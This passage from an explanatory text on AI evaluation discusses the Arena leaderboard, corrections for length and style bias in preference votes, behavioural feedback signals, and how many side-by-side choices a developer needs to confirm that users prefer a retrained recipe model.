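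Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This is a reason to keep the data and methods open to outside checks, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

### Separating style from substance

Voters tend to choose longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate this effect by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula is

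log-odds of choosing A = score of A − score of B + w × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

where w is the effect of length, which the program estimates from the votes along with the scores. Dividing by the combined length makes a difference of 20 words matter more between short answers than between long ones. The researchers added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

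LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, adds emojis and tone to the factors considered. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when the formula included all the factors together, length had about eight times the weight of a very positive tone. Much of the advantage of very positive answers may therefore have come from their length or from the models that wrote them.

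Correcting votes for length and formatting can hide real differences in quality. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and a developer can't tell from the votes whether users preferred the explanation or the length. Headings that only decorate a chat answer can help a cook find the next step in a recipe, and a story may need 500 more words for its ending. A developer can test whether the headings help by giving users the same recipe with and without them.

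Arena has used the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into side-by-side choices. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now adds a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking, also based on choices within ordinary chats, that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

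Popularity is also a poor guide to accuracy. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with a check of whether an answer's claims are true, and found only a weak correlation between votes and accuracy. In October, Arena announced that training on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit criteria, had moved the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place in Arena's image ranking. This is good evidence that the training produced pictures Arena's voters like. A designer who needs pictures for a cookbook can use the ranking to choose three or four generators to try, then compare them on the dishes in the book.

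### Learning from what people do next

Arena's ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, is based on user behaviour instead of side-by-side votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, then records whether the user presses approve or disapprove, praises or complains, and accepts the agent's corrections. Because assignment is random, a lasting difference in these signals comes from the models rather than from the kinds of people who choose them, although this doesn't show that the signals measure the right thing.

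Arena at first scored how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes five mistakes and fixes four, while another makes one and doesn't fix it. The first would score 80% and the second 0%, although both leave one mistake unfixed and the second caused far less trouble. In September 2026, Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time.

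Follow-up messages can also serve as training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two collections of real chats. They tested whether it helps to train on the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, in addition to whether it was positive or negative. Adding the content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. A request for a week of dinners for a family with two allergies is more like a WildBench question.

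A change of subject is also hard to interpret. A user who asks for a soup recipe and then a dessert recipe may have loved the soup or given up on it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a training method that uses follow-up messages. When the follow-up was unrelated to the model's answer, the training signal was close to zero. The method therefore avoids learning from irrelevant messages, but it also learns almost nothing from disappointed users who change the subject without complaining.

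People give more signals unintentionally than deliberately. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowd workers and used webcams to estimate where they looked while reading answers to 1,336 questions. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. By the formula for bits, each prediction then carries about eight times as much information, but still only 0.06 bits. Training with the improved reward model also nearly tripled the relative gain in answer quality across eight language models, though the gain may still be small.

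The workers knew a camera was recording them, and most users of a recipe app would probably refuse one. Attention is also hard to interpret. A cook may stare at step 4 because it is clever or because it makes no sense. Edits are easier to interpret, as the earlier comparison of corrections and choices suggests, but only some users make them.

### Checking that a change helped

Suppose a developer has retrained a recipe model and wants to know whether users prefer the new recipes to the old ones. The number of side-by-side choices needed depends mostly on how small a preference the test should detect. For a true preference p, it is

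n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when users have no preference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a preference of size p.

| True preference for the new version | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Leading models can differ very little in Arena's rankings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, lists the top two models in early September 2026 at 1507 and 1505 points, with the top ten all within 15 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time. A 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time, and confirming it would take more than 230,000 direct choices between the two models.

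The formula assumes independent choices, but several choices by one person are not independent. If each person makes m choices and the correlation between them is r, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With eight choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4. Detecting a 55% preference then takes about 1,880 choices from 235 people, instead of 780 from 98.

The developer should also set the sample size in advance. Checking the result five times and stopping as soon as it looks significant raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

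Even a clear win shows only that people preferred the new recipes on the page. Other signals support other claims:

| Signal | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | People prefer the new version when they first see it |
| Thumbs, with users assigned at random | The new version changes how often people approve or complain straight away |
| Regenerations, copies and downloads, with users assigned at random | The new version changes what people do next |
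| Edits and follow-up messages | People notice these particular faults or want these changes |
| Position in a public arena | That site's voters choose the model more often for their own requests |
| A later question, with users assigned at random | The soups turned out better, if the people who reply are typical |

The later question has to go to a separate group of users, because people who saw both recipes will cook the one they liked more. As with other hindsight ratings, the fairest way to compare the recipes is to assign them at random to people who have agreed to cook whichever one they receive.

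If 60% of soups from the old version succeed, detecting a rise to 70% takes about 360 replies for each version. At a reply rate of 40%, that means about 900 cooks per version, plus follow-up with some of those who don't answer. A small app may not have that many cooks, but its team can ask the ones it has about specific failures, such as hard lentils or a wrong cooking time, and use a supervised tasting to find out which soup people like more.
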